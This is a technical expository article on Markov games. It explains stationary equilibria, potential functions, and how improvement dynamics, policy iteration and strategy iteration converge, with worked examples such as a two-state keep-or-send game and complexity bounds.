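# Improvement Dynamics and Potential Functions for Finding Equilibria in Markov Games

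## Markov games, equilibria and potential functions

A Markov game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers, called players, who act repeatedly in an environment that changes in response to their actions. Firms competing for a market are a standard example, since the prices they set this year affect next year's demand. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953 under the name stochastic game, for two players with exactly opposed interests. Economists, control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers, who study systems that learn from rewards, now use it for any number of players.

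The usual question about such a game is which behaviour is stable, meaning that no player would do better by changing alone. To find stable behaviour, improvement dynamics start with any behaviour for all players and let one player at a time switch to something better for that player, until nobody can gain by switching. It is not obvious that this process ever ends. The standard way to prove that it does is to find a potential function, a number that rises with every such switch.

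### The game and its values

A Markov game has n players, a finite set of states, and a finite set of actions for each player in each state. At each time step the players observe the current state s and choose their actions simultaneously. The state and the combination of actions, a, determine the reward r_i(s, a) for each player i and the probability p(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. A reward received t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

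A stationary policy is a rule for choosing a player's action from the current state alone, and the rule is the same at every time step. The choice may be random; a pure policy assigns one action to each state. A joint policy π consists of one policy for each player. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, the basic model of planning under uncertainty, and a Markov game with one state is a one-shot game repeated for ever.

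Under a joint policy the states follow a Markov chain. Let P be its matrix of transition probabilities and r_i the vector of player i's expected rewards in each state. Player i's value V_i(s) is the expected discounted total of i's rewards when play starts in s. It equals the reward now plus γ times the value of wherever the game goes next, so V_i = r_i + γP V_i, and therefore

V_i = (I − γP)⁻¹ r_i,

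where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists. In each row of I − γP the diagonal entry exceeds the combined size of the other entries by 1 − γ, and a matrix with that property cannot have zero as an eigenvalue. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, used this argument to show that the values are unique. The entry of the inverse in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ from a start in s.

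Many results concern turn-based games, in which at most one player has a choice in each state. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, describes one small enough to work by hand. Player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 in state 2. Each can keep the game in its current state or send it to the other, and γ is 3/4.

| State and chooser | Action | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 | Next state |
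|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, player 1 | keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State 1, player 1 | send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| State 2, player 2 | keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| State 2, player 2 | send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose both players always send. The game then alternates between the two states, so P has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and I − γP has rows (1, −3/4) and (−3/4, 1). The determinant of I − γP is 1 − 9/16 = 7/16, and its inverse has rows (16/7, 12/7) and (12/7, 16/7). Player 2 earns 3 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, so V_2(1) = 3 × 16/7 ≈ 6.86 and V_2(2) = 3 × 12/7 ≈ 5.14. Player 1 earns nothing in either state, so its value is 0 in both. Each row of the inverse sums to 4, which is 1/(1 − γ), the discounted length of the game.

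### Equilibrium

Write u_i(π) for player i's value from an agreed start, and π_−i for the policies of everyone except i. A joint policy π is an ε-Nash equilibrium if

u_i(π) ≥ u_i(π′_i, π_−i) − ε

for every player i and every alternative policy π′_i. No player can gain more than ε by changing alone. With ε = 0 the equilibrium is exact. It is enough to test stationary alternatives, and even pure ones. Once the others hold to stationary policies, the remaining player faces a Markov decision process, and every such process has an optimal policy that is stationary and pure.

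Papers differ in how they choose the starting state, which matters when comparing their guarantees. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) draws the first state uniformly at random, while *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) requires the equilibrium inequality to hold for every starting distribution. This choice doesn't affect exact equilibria as long as every state has a positive chance of coming first, but it does affect approximate ones. With a uniform start over ten states, an ε of 0.01 still allows a player to gain up to 0.1 from one particular state. Papers also scale values differently. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) multiplies all values by 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.99 a gain of 0.01 in its units is a gain of 1 in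 the unscaled discounted total.

Every finite discounted Markov game has an exact equilibrium in stationary policies. Fink and Masayuki Takahashi both proved this in 1964, in the same volume of the same journal. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026), which includes a short history of the field, calls their proofs independent, but Takahashi's article cites Fink's and describes its own argument as closely related.

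Fink's proof starts from an arbitrary joint policy x. For each player, it finds the best value attainable against the other players' policies in x by repeating a one-step look-ahead. Each repetition multiplies the error by at most γ, so the values converge to a unique limit. The proof then collects, for each player and state, all the action probabilities that achieve this best value. These form a convex set because the look-ahead is linear in the player's own probabilities at that state, and the mapping from x to these sets has a closed graph. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees some x that belongs to its own set, which means every player already plays as well as possible against the rest. Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, allowed infinite (compact) action sets and replaced discounting with a positive probability that the game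 stops at each step. A constant stopping probability of 1 − γ has the same effect as a discount factor of γ.

The theorem does not give a method for finding the equilibrium, and the equilibrium may need randomising. Pure stationary policies suffice in a turn-based game with two opposed players, as Shapley noted, but the keep-or-send game shows that they can fail when interests are only partly opposed. Player 2 prefers to send if player 1 sends (5.14 against 4 from state 2) and to keep if player 1 keeps (4 against 0). Player 1 prefers to keep if player 2 sends (4 against 0 from state 1) and to send if player 2 keeps (9 against 4). So in each of the four pure joint policies, one player can gain by switching.

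The only stationary equilibrium is mixed, and indifference conditions determine it. Player 2 will randomise only if keeping and sending are worth the same. Keeping for ever is worth 4 from state 2, so sending must also be worth 4, which requires V_2(1) = 16/3. If player 1 sends with probability p, then V_2(1) = p(3 + 3/4 × 4) + (1 − p)(3/4 × 16/3) = 4 + 2p, so p must be 2/3. The same calculation for player 1 shows that player 2 must send with probability 5/12. Zinkevich and his co-authors found it surprising that randomness is necessary here, since each player always knows the state and the other's past actions, so neither has private information to hide.

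Hansen and Nie prove that a two-player turn-based game with rational data always has a stationary equilibrium with rational probabilities. They also construct three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium involves irrational probabilities, and no procedure that moves among pure policies can reach such an equilibrium.

### Improvement steps and potentials

An improvement step is a change of policy by one player that raises that player's own value while the others stay fixed. A best response is an improvement step to the best policy available. An improvement path is a sequence of joint policies, each reached from the previous one by an improvement step. Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, treats a finite game as a directed graph whose points are the pure joint choices, with an arrow from one to another wherever one player gains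 by changing only their own choice. A pure equilibrium is a point with no outgoing arrow. Improvement dynamics follow the arrows and must end if the graph has no loops. In the keep-or-send game, the four gains form a loop.

In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the first general class of games without loops, called congestion games. Each player picks from a set of shared resources, such as roads, and the cost of a resource depends only on how many players use it. Suppose two drivers each choose between two roads. Road A takes 2 minutes for one car and 5 minutes each for two, while road B takes 3 minutes for one car and 6 minutes each for two. To compute a function Φ, we add up each road's times for one car, two cars and so on, up to the number using it, then sum over the roads and negate the total. With both drivers on A, Φ = −(2 + 5) = −7.

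| | Driver 2 on A | Driver 2 on B |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 on A | 5 and 5 minutes, Φ = −7 | 2 and 3 minutes, Φ = −5 |
| Driver 1 on B | 3 and 2 minutes, Φ = −5 | 6 and 6 minutes, Φ = −9 |

If both drivers are on A and driver 1 moves to B, driver 1 saves 2 minutes and Φ rises by 2. If both are on B and driver 1 moves to A, driver 1 saves 4 minutes and Φ rises by 4. The time saved equals the increase in Φ in every congestion game, because a driver who switches roads removes the last term from one road's sum and adds the next term to another's, and those two terms are the driver's old and new travel times.

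Dov Monderer and Shapley turned this observation into a general theory in *Potential Games* (1996). They distinguished several kinds of potential by how closely the function Φ must follow a player's change in payoff when that player alone changes strategy. For an exact potential, the change in Φ equals the change in payoff. For a weighted potential, the change in payoff is w_i times the change in Φ, where w_i is a positive constant for player i. For an ordinal potential, Φ rises exactly when the payoff does.

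The driver example illustrates all three kinds of potential. With the payoffs in the table, Φ is an exact potential. If payoffs are in dollars and driver 2 values each minute at two dollars, Φ is a weighted potential with w_2 = 2. Suppose instead that driver 2 incurs a penalty equivalent to 10 minutes for any trip longer than 4 minutes. Driver 2 then gains the equivalent of 12 minutes by leaving a crowded A and 14 by leaving a crowded B, while Φ rises by 2 and 4. No single weight fits both changes, but Φ still changes in the same direction as driver 2's payoff, so it remains an ordinal potential. An exact potential also remains an ordinal potential under any increasing transformation of the payoffs, so a game whose payoffs have an exact potential only after taking logarithms still has an ordinal potential in the original payoffs.

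Any of the three potentials rules out endless improvement in a finite game. Φ rises at every step of an improvement path, so the path never returns to a joint choice it has left. Since there are only finitely many joint choices, the path must stop. It can stop only where no player has an improvement step, which is a pure equilibrium, so a pure equilibrium exists. A shorter proof of existence is that any joint choice that maximizes Φ is a pure equilibrium, because an improvement step from it would raise Φ above its maximum.

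The argument uses only one direction of the ordinal condition, that Φ rises whenever a player gains. Monderer and Shapley called a function with this weaker property a generalised ordinal potential, and in a finite game one exists exactly when there are no improvement loops. Milchtaich gives a short proof that the absence of loops guarantees such a function. If there are no loops, every joint choice s has a longest improvement path starting from it. Let Φ(s) be minus the length of that path. Any improvement step out of s leads to a point whose longest path is at least one step shorter, so Φ rises. In the drivers' game, Φ is −1 when both take the same road and 0 when they split up. Computing Φ this way means exploring the whole graph, so the construction has little practical use, but it shows that a potential exists whenever improvement dynamics must end.

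A termination proof also has to match the steps the procedure takes. A function that rises with every best response may not rise with every smaller improvement, and a game can have cycles of improvements without having any cycles of best responses. A proof that best-response steps terminate therefore does not cover a program that accepts any gain.

### What changes when the game has states

The definitions carry over to Markov games with values in place of payoffs. Guo and colleagues define a Markov potential game as one with a function Φ(s, π) that changes by exactly as much as the deviating player's value, for every starting state s and every change of policy by one player. Because policies can randomise, there are infinitely many of them, and the finiteness argument does not apply directly. A path could keep rising forever by smaller and smaller amounts. The argument does apply if players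 are restricted to pure stationary policies, which are finite in number. An endpoint is then an equilibrium against randomised policies too, since a player who can gain at all can gain with a pure policy. Alternatively, players can refuse any step that gains less than a fixed amount, which ends the path whenever Φ is bounded and a gain of that size forces some minimum rise in Φ. Neither restriction guarantees a short path. A turn-based game with twenty states and two actions in each already has 1,048,576 pure joint policies.

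Finding a potential is harder than in one-shot games because changing an action in one state affects how often the game visits the other states, so values are not linear in a player's policy. When player 2 always sends in the keep-or-send game, player 1's value from state 1 is 4 if player 1 always keeps and 0 if player 1 always sends. An even mixture gives 16/11 ≈ 1.45 rather than the average of 2, because it halves the reward per visit and also cuts the discounted number of visits to state 1 from 4 to about 2.91.

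Jin and colleagues prove that when a player changes policy in a single state, the value moves steadily in one direction. This can fail when the player changes policy in two states at once. Their example has three states and γ = 5/6, with one player controlling states A and B. As the player shifts probability from action 2 to action 1 in both states, the value from A rises from 2.57 to 2.64 at the halfway point, then falls to 2.56. (These figures use the paper's formula, which gives a reward in A of 1.1 for action 1 and 1 for action 2. The paper's list of rewards swaps the two, and with those rewards the value only falls.) The player's best policy is still pure, but it takes action 1 in one state and action 2 in the other, so comparing only the two original policies would miss it.

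## Computing one improvement step

### Looking one step ahead

With the other players' policies fixed, player i's problem is a Markov decision process in which the others are part of the environment. If they randomise, player i's reward for an action in state s is the average over their choices there, and the chances of the next state are averages of the same kind. An improvement step takes three calculations:

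1. Solve V_i = r_i + γP V_i for the current joint policy.
2. For each state s where player i has a choice, and each action a, compute Q_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V_i(s′). This is the value of playing a once and then returning to the current policy.
3. Pick one or more states in which some action has Q_i(s, a) above V_i(s), and play that action there from now on.

The look-ahead gain of action a for player i in state s is Q_i(s, a) − V_i(s). In the keep-or-send game with both players sending, player 1's value is 0 in both states. Keeping once in state 1 gives player 1 a payoff of 1 + 3/4 × 0 = 1, a look-ahead gain of 1, so player 1 should switch. Keeping once in state 2 would give player 2 a payoff of 1 + 3/4 × 5.14 = 4.86. This is less than player 2's current value of 5.14, so player 2 has no improving action.

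After the switch player 1's value is 4 from state 1 and 3 from state 2. It rose by more than the look-ahead gain because the new policy uses the better action on every visit, not just once. The exact relation is

V′_i − V_i = (I − γP′)⁻¹ g,

where V′_i and P′ belong to the new policy and g lists the look-ahead gain of the new policy's choice in each state (0 where nothing changed). To derive it, write V′_i = r′_i + γP′V′_i, subtract V_i from both sides, and split γP′V′_i into γP′V_i and γP′(V′_i − V_i). The inverse contains expected discounted numbers of visits, so each visit to a state adds that state's look-ahead gain to the total. Player 1 makes 4 discounted visits to state 1 when starting there and 3 when starting in state 2.

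Visit counts are never negative. If the player switches only where the look-ahead improves, no entry of g is negative either, so the value cannot fall from any starting state. Starting from a state where the player switched, the value rises by at least that state's look-ahead gain, because the start counts as one visit. Jin and colleagues prove the same thing without the inverse by repeatedly applying the new policy's one-step look-ahead to the old values. The first application lowers no value, so no later one does either, and the limit is the value of the new policy. The argument does not cover a change that includes even one state with a negative look-ahead gain. Such a change may raise or lower the value, and the only way to find out is to solve the linear system for the new policy.

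The relation also gives a stopping test. If no action in any state has a look-ahead gain above δ, then no alternative policy can gain more than δ/(1 − γ), because the discounted visits from any start add up to 1/(1 − γ). When δ = 0, the player is already at a best response. Therefore, a player who can gain by changing actions in many states can always gain by changing one action in one state.

### Mixing two actions in one state

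Changes in a single state have a further property, which holds even when the player randomises. Let player i play action a in state s with probability 1 − θ and action a′ with probability θ, and leave everything else unchanged. Write u(θ) for the player's value from any agreed start. As noted earlier, u moves in one direction as θ goes from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues also prove bounds on how far it has moved at each θ. Whenever the two ends differ,

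(1 − γ)θ ≤ [u(θ) − u(0)] / [u(1) − u(0)] ≤ θ/(1 − γ).

The middle term is the share of the full change that the mixture achieves. If value were linear in the policy, this share would be exactly θ. The property is called pseudo-linearity.

The proof rests on the fact that only row s of the transition matrix depends on θ. Let d be the difference between the next-state probabilities of a′ and those of a, and let M = (I − γP)⁻¹ at θ = 0. Changing one row is a rank-one change, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after such a change in terms of the old inverse. Inserting it into the formula for the value and collecting terms leaves

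u(θ) = u(0) + θ E g / (1 − γθD).

Here E is the expected discounted number of visits to s from the start, and g is the look-ahead gain of a′ when the current action is a. D is the difference between the discounted visits to s that follow a′ and those that follow a, counted from the next state onwards.

It remains to bound D. Let x be the number of discounted visits to s that follow a, so that starting in s yields 1 + γx visits. After a′, the game may never return to s, and if it does, the discounted visits from then on total at most 1 + γx. So D is at least −x and at most 1 + γx − x. Since x is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), D lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1. The denominator 1 − γθD is therefore always positive, so u increases with θ when g is positive and decreases when g is negative. Dividing the formula by its value at θ = 1 gives the share as θ(1 − γD)/(1 − γθD). The share falls as D grows, so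 the largest possible D gives the lower bound and the smallest gives the upper bound.

Neither g nor D depends on where the game starts, so a change in one state raises the value from every start or lowers it from every start, apart from starts that never reach s. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues, 2019) had already shown this for one player. It calls the result the "line theorem" and doesn't include the bounds on the share. Its example is a player who can either wait, with reward 0, or leave, with reward 1, which ends the game. A player who leaves with probability μ at each step has value μ/(1 − γ(1 − μ)). At γ = 0.9, leaving with probability 0.1 has value 0.53, compared with 1 for leaving at once. Changing a policy that always leaves so that it waits with probability 0.1 lowers the value by only 0.011. At θ = 0.1 the bounds on the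 share are 0.01 and 1, so the lower bound is nearly exact here.

As the previous section noted, checking pure deviations is enough to test for an equilibrium. When each player controls one state, the theorem gives a direct proof. Any mixture of several actions can be split into one action and a mixture of the rest, and its value lies between the values of these two parts. At least one part therefore does at least as well as the whole mixture, and repeating this step on that part eventually leaves a single action that does too. The full check needs one test for each action in the game.

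The lower bound also limits how often a player can use a bad action in an approximate equilibrium. If a′ is worth G less than a, a policy that mixes the two and plays a′ with probability θ loses at least (1 − γ)θG, so in an ε-Nash equilibrium θ is at most ε/((1 − γ)G). With γ = 0.9, G = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound allows the player to use the worse action up to a tenth of the time. Jin and colleagues need this bound to pass from exact to approximate equilibria in their hardness proofs.

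### Players who control several states

The theorem fails when a player changes two states together, as the three-state example in the previous section showed. Starting from state A, the pure policy that plays action 2 in both states is worth 2.57, and the one that plays action 1 in both is worth 2.56. Playing action 1 in A and action 2 in B is worth 3.30, while playing action 2 in A and action 1 in B is worth 1.86. Switching both states from action 2 to action 1 therefore combines a good change in A with a bad change in B, and the two nearly cancel. A player who tests one state at a time finds the policy worth 3.30, whether they start with action 1 in both states or action 2 in both. The example also matters for judging proofs, because Jin and colleagues report that Dmitrii Lozovanu claimed in 2018 a version of the monotonicity for all turn-based games, including those in which a player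 controls several states.

Jin and colleagues extend the one-state results to all Markov games by replacing each player i with one copy per state. The copy for state s chooses only i's action in s but receives i's reward in every state. A game with n players and |S| states becomes a game with n|S| players and the same policies. Any gain a copy can make is also a gain for the original player, so an exact equilibrium of the original game is an exact equilibrium of the copied one.

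The converse holds with a loss of accuracy. If a joint policy is a ((1 − γ)ε/|S|)-Nash equilibrium of the copied game, it is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the original. Suppose some original player could gain more than ε. Then some state s must have a look-ahead gain above (1 − γ)ε, and the copy for s can raise its value from s by more than that amount. The start state is uniformly random, so s comes first with probability 1/|S|, and the copy's average gain over starts is only guaranteed to exceed (1 − γ)ε/|S|. At γ = 0.9 with 20 states, an ε of 0.1 in the original game requires 0.0005 in the copied one. The factor 1 − γ accounts for cases in which the original player can collect small gains in many states along a path, while a single copy collects only one of them.

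The copying preserves a game's equilibria, but it does not give localised rewards to a game with several states per player, because a copy also receives rewards in states it does not control. The log potential depends on localised rewards, so it is not available for the copied game.

### How far to move and how much gain to require

A program can make one switch and move on to the next player, or it can repeat the look-ahead until the current player has a full best response. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021) uses full best responses in Markov potential games with a fixed number of time steps. Each player solves its own decision problem by reinforcement learning while the others keep their policies fixed. A full best response gives the player the largest gain available, but some of the computation may be wasted because the next player's policy change can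 make a different response better.

Jin and colleagues use single switches for turn-based games in which each player controls one state and all rewards are localised and non-negative. They first raise every reward below (1 − γ)ε/2 to that level so that no player's value is zero. This changes values by at most ε/2, which leaves the other half of ε as the minimum gain for a switch. Their procedure then goes through the players and their actions, makes the first switch that gains at least ε/2, and starts again from the new joint policy. It stops when a full pass finds no such switch.

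As written, the procedure solves a new linear system for every action it tries, which takes on the order of n³ operations for n states. With the rank-one formula, the program can invert one matrix to get M, then use M to compute the exact value of each single switch in about n operations. With 100 states and 10 actions in each, a pass takes a few million operations instead of about a billion. After accepting a switch, the program can update M with the Sherman–Morrison formula in on the order of n² operations, though it should occasionally recompute M from scratch to remove accumulated rounding error.

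At each step, Guo and colleagues instead compute the best look-ahead gain for every player in every state and change only the player and state where it is largest. They also add a small bonus for randomising, of strength τ, which makes the best one-step choice unique. This choice plays each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), so no separate optimisation is necessary. Because the resulting policies are randomised, the argument from a finite number of pure policies does not apply, so they bound the players' average remaining gain over the whole run. The method needs a coordinator who can see every player's gains.

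The required gain must be set according to the quantity that the program measures. The table gives the largest threshold that still guarantees an ε-Nash equilibrium when no player finds a gain above it. The last column uses γ = 0.9, 20 states and ε = 0.1.

| Quantity measured | Threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a full best response | ε | 0.1 |
| Look-ahead gain in each state | (1 − γ)ε | 0.01 |
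| Gain from one switch, starting in the switched state | (1 − γ)ε | 0.01 |
| Gain from one switch, with a uniformly random start | (1 − γ)ε/\|S\| | 0.0005 |

If each player controls only one state, a single switch is already a full best response, and the first row applies. When players control many states, using ε itself as the threshold for single switches makes the program stop too early, and a player may still be able to gain far more than ε by changing actions in several states.

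A threshold of zero is a poor choice even when the aim is an exact equilibrium, because two actions with equal value can differ in the last digit after a linear solve. The program can then switch back and forth between them without improving. A small positive threshold prevents this, as does a rule that the player keeps the current action in a tie. Values estimated by simulation need a larger threshold that covers their sampling error.

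### Whose turn it is

The calculations so far assume that only one player changes policy at a time. Suppose two players each choose A or B in a game with a single state and γ = 0.9, and both receive 1 at each step when their choices match and 0 when they don't. Their common value is a potential, so improvement by one player at a time must end. If player 1 plays A and player 2 plays B, the value to both is 0. Either player could raise it to 10 by switching alone, which would reach an equilibrium. But if both switch in the same round, they mismatch again, and in the next round both switch back. They alternate forever and earn nothing.

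Both players calculated correctly, but each did so against a policy that the other was about to change. A potential is guaranteed to rise when one player improves, but not when two players change together. One player can safely switch actions in many states at once because the same set of values can be used to evaluate all the switches. Several players in a turn-based game can also do this if they all receive the same rewards, since together they act like one decision-maker who switches wherever the look-ahead improves. The coordination game fails because both players choose in the same state, and neither look-ahead accounts for the other's change.

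Such cycles are typical of large two-player potential games. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, study one-shot games in which both players receive the same payoff, drawn at random for each pair of actions. They prove that with enough actions, simultaneous best responses reach a cycle of length two within log ε/log(3/4) rounds, with probability at least 1 − ε. For a probability of 99%, that is about 16 rounds. In the cycle, the players alternate between (a, b) and (a′, b′), while (a, b′) and (a′, b) are both equilibria.

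Their proof explains the cycle by splitting the players' choices into two chains. In the first, player 1's choice in round 1 responds to player 2's initial action, player 2's choice in round 2 responds to that choice, and so on. The remaining choices form the second chain in the same way. Each chain is an ordinary sequence of best responses in turn, so it raises the potential until it stops at an equilibrium. The players converge only if both chains end at the same equilibrium, which is unlikely when there are many. Such a game with n actions per player has n²/(2n − 1) pure equilibria on average, or about 25 for 50 actions, according to *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026).

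With three players the two-chain argument no longer works, because each response depends on two other players' last moves. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues simulated 1,000 three-player games with 50 actions each and found that simultaneous best responses reached an equilibrium with high probability, as they also did with four players. The paper has no proof for these cases. No general guarantee is possible, because adding a third player whose choice affects nobody to the coordination game leaves the first two alternating as before. Simultaneous moves are safer when each player changes its policy only slightly. Guo and colleagues prove bounds for players who all take small gradient steps at once, but the permitted step size shrinks in proportion to the number of players.

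When players move one at a time, the order matters less in a potential game than in other games because it cannot stop the procedure from ending. It can still determine which equilibrium the procedure reaches. In the coordination game, the players end up on B if player 1 moves first and on A if player 2 does. If the payoff for matching on A were 2 instead of 1, the order would determine whether they reached the better equilibrium, so it is worth running the procedure several times with different orders and starting policies.

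Without a potential, the order in which players move can decide whether the procedure ends. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, study randomly drawn one-shot games that need not have a potential. In large games, best responses in a fixed cyclic order almost never reach a pure equilibrium, while best responses in random order almost always reach one if it exists. For two players, Karelas and colleagues find that turn-taking best responses in a common-interest game have no cycles other than its equilibria, whereas with independent payoffs the longest cycle typically has a length of order √n. They also report a result of Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza that, with independent payoffs, switching to any improving action reaches a pure equilibrium with high probability if there is one, while always switching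 to the best action does not. A program for a game of unknown type should therefore choose the next player at random and sometimes accept less than the largest gain. This is good practice but not guaranteed to work in a Markov game, because these results come from games with independently drawn payoffs, while the values of different policies in a Markov game all depend on the same rewards and transitions.

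## Improvement with one player or two opposed players

With one player, or two players whose interests are exactly opposed, there is no need to search for a potential function. The values themselves rise each round, and how fast they rise limits how many rounds the procedure can take.

### One player

Howard's policy iteration, introduced in 1960, evaluates the current policy, computes the look-ahead gain of every action, and switches all states simultaneously to their actions with the largest gain. A state keeps its current action if that action ties for the largest gain. The method stops when no state switches.

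As the previous section showed, such switches never lower the value of any state, and they raise the value of every state that switched. The sum of the values over all states is therefore a potential, and since there are finitely many pure policies, the method stops at an optimal one. The proof relies on the rule for ties, and Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010) warn in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* that the method may never stop without it.

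To see how fast the values rise, compare a round with a simpler operation T, which turns a list of values V into the list

(TV)(s) = max_a [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

T is the one-step look-ahead from Fink's proof, so each application cuts the largest distance to the optimal values V* to at most γ times what it was. Each round of Howard's method does at least as well. Where V denotes the old policy's values, TV is what the player earns by using the new actions for one step and the old policy afterwards. The new policy uses the new actions at every step, and its values are no lower than the old policy's, so they lie between TV and V*. At γ = 0.9, 22 rounds cut the distance to less than a tenth of its starting value, and 44 rounds to less than a hundredth.

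A shrinking distance to V* doesn't by itself prove that the method reaches V* exactly within a number of rounds that depends only on the size of the problem, because two policies can differ in value by an arbitrarily small amount. Yinyu Ye proved such a bound in 2011 by showing that at least one action permanently leaves the policy every fixed number of rounds.

Let Q* be the look-ahead values computed from V*, and call V*(s) − Q*(s, a) the loss of action a in state s. Optimal actions have a loss of 0. Suppose the current policy's worst action is a in state s, with loss ℓ. The policy falls short of V* by the sum of its losses, weighted by visits, which is at most ℓ/(1 − γ) from any start. After j more rounds, the shortfall is at most γ^j ℓ/(1 − γ). But a policy that still plays a in s falls short by at least ℓ when it starts from s, because the start counts as a visit. The policy can therefore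 still play a in s only while γ^j ≥ 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9 this fails from j = 22 onwards, so every 22 rounds permanently remove at least one action until only optimal ones are left.

Ye's own proof used linear programming duality instead of the comparison with T, and gave a bound of O(mn/(1 − γ) · log(n/(1 − γ))) rounds for n states and m actions in total. Hansen and colleagues added the comparison and removed a factor of n from the bound. For a fixed γ both bounds are strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions and does not depend on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have.

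### Two players with opposite interests

Now suppose that the game is turn-based and player 2 pays whatever player 1 receives. Let V stand for player 1's values, which player 2 wants to keep low. Strategy iteration gives the players different roles:

1. Fix player 1's policy and compute a full best response for player 2. This is a one-player problem, so Howard's method solves it.
2. Solve the linear system for V under these two policies.
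3. In every state that player 1 controls, switch to the action with the highest look-ahead value, keeping the current action in a tie.
4. Return to step 1, or stop if nothing switched.

In the keep-or-send game with new rewards, player 1 receives 1 from player 2 for keeping in state 1 and 0.5 whenever player 2 keeps in state 2. Sending gives no reward, and γ is still 3/4. Player 1 starts by sending. Player 2's best response is also to send, so both states have value 0. Keeping has a look-ahead gain of 1 for player 1, so player 1 switches, which raises the value of state 1 to 4. Player 2 would now lose 3/4 × 4 = 3 by sending the game back to state 1 and 2 by keeping it in state 2, so player 2 switches to keeping. The values of states 1 and 2 are then 4 and 2. Sending from state 1 would be worth only 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 to player 1, so the procedure stops at an equilibrium.

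Player 1's values rose even though player 2 changed policy to hurt player 1. The relation V′ − V = (I − γP′)⁻¹g from the previous section explains why, since it also holds when both players change their policies. The entries of g in player 1's states are non-negative because player 1 switched only where the look-ahead improved. The entries in player 2's states are also non-negative because player 2 was already at a best response, so none of its actions, followed by the old policies, could push the value below V. In the example, g is (1, 0.5) and play starting in either state makes four discounted visits to that state, so the values rise by 4 and 2.

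The quantity that rises is the value player 1's policy guarantees against every opponent. It depends only on player 1's policy, and it is not a potential in the sense of Monderer and Shapley, because an improvement by player 2 lowers player 1's value. The proof doesn't cover a program in which player 2 makes a single improving switch instead of a full best response, because some action of player 2 may then still have a negative entry in g.

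It also doesn't cover a program that lets both players switch greedily in the same round. That method needs only one linear system per round, but *Algorithms for Linear Equations with Min and Max Operators* (Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues, 2026) recalls from earlier work that it need not converge, even in turn-based games. A program that checks for loops here must remember more than the last two rounds, because the two-round alternation of the coordination game can't occur between opposed players in a turn-based game. If the policy pairs (σ, τ) and (σ′, τ′) each led to the other, player 1's switches would give V(σ′, τ) ≥ V(σ, τ) and V(σ, τ′) ≥ V(σ′, τ′), while player 2's switches would give V(σ, τ) ≥ V(σ, τ′) and V(σ′, τ′) ≥ V(σ′, τ). Together these inequalities would make all four values equal, so neither player would have had a reason to switch.

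The bound on the number of rounds carries over from one player with almost no change. The values still rise at least as fast as under T, with a minimum in place of the maximum in player 2's states. The action with the largest loss always belongs to player 1, since deviations by player 2 from optimal play can only help player 1. Hansen and colleagues conclude that strategy iteration ends after at most

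(m + 1)(1 + log_{1/γ}(n²/(1 − γ)))

rounds. The result came as a surprise because Ye's proof relied on linear programming, and nobody knew a compact linear program for two-player games.

The n² arises because their proof adds up the shortfall over all states. The version above uses the largest shortfall in any one state, so it doesn't need this factor. It also needs to count only the actions that player 1 can drop, which are all of player 1's actions except one per state. The table compares the two counts for a game with 100 states and 10 actions in each, where player 1 controls half of the states and so has 10⁵⁰ pure policies.

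| γ | Rounds by the published formula | Rounds by the largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 110,000 | 9,900 |
| 0.99 | about 1.4 million | about 207,000 |
| 0.999 | about 16 million | about 3.1 million |

These are worst-case guarantees, and in practice the method usually needs far fewer rounds. Chatterjee and colleagues have since improved the best known bound for a fixed discount factor by another logarithmic factor.

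### When the discount factor nears 1

The bound grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). This is harmless if γ is a fixed number like 0.9, but not if γ is part of the input. A discount factor of 1 − 2⁻³⁰ takes about 30 binary digits to write down, while 1/(1 − γ) is about a billion.

The growth occurs in actual examples, so it is not just a weakness of the proof. In 2009, Oliver Friedmann constructed turn-based games on which strategy iteration takes exponentially many rounds when there is no discounting or when γ is part of the input. John Fearnley did the same for Howard's method with one player in 2010. Both constructions make the policy behave like a binary counter, which passes through nearly every setting of its digits before it stops. In 2026, Disser, Loho and colleagues published further lower bounds for policy iteration, which carry over to the simplex method for linear programming.

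In all of these examples, player 1 can reach an optimal policy in at most as many switches as it has states. Whenever player 1's policy is not optimal, at least one state has a positive look-ahead gain for switching to the action of a chosen optimal policy. Otherwise, the same relation between gains and values would show that the optimal policy is no better against the current opponent. Each such switch removes one disagreement with the optimal policy, which gives the bound. But nobody knows the optimal actions in advance, and a rule based on the size of the gain can repeatedly pick the wrong switches.

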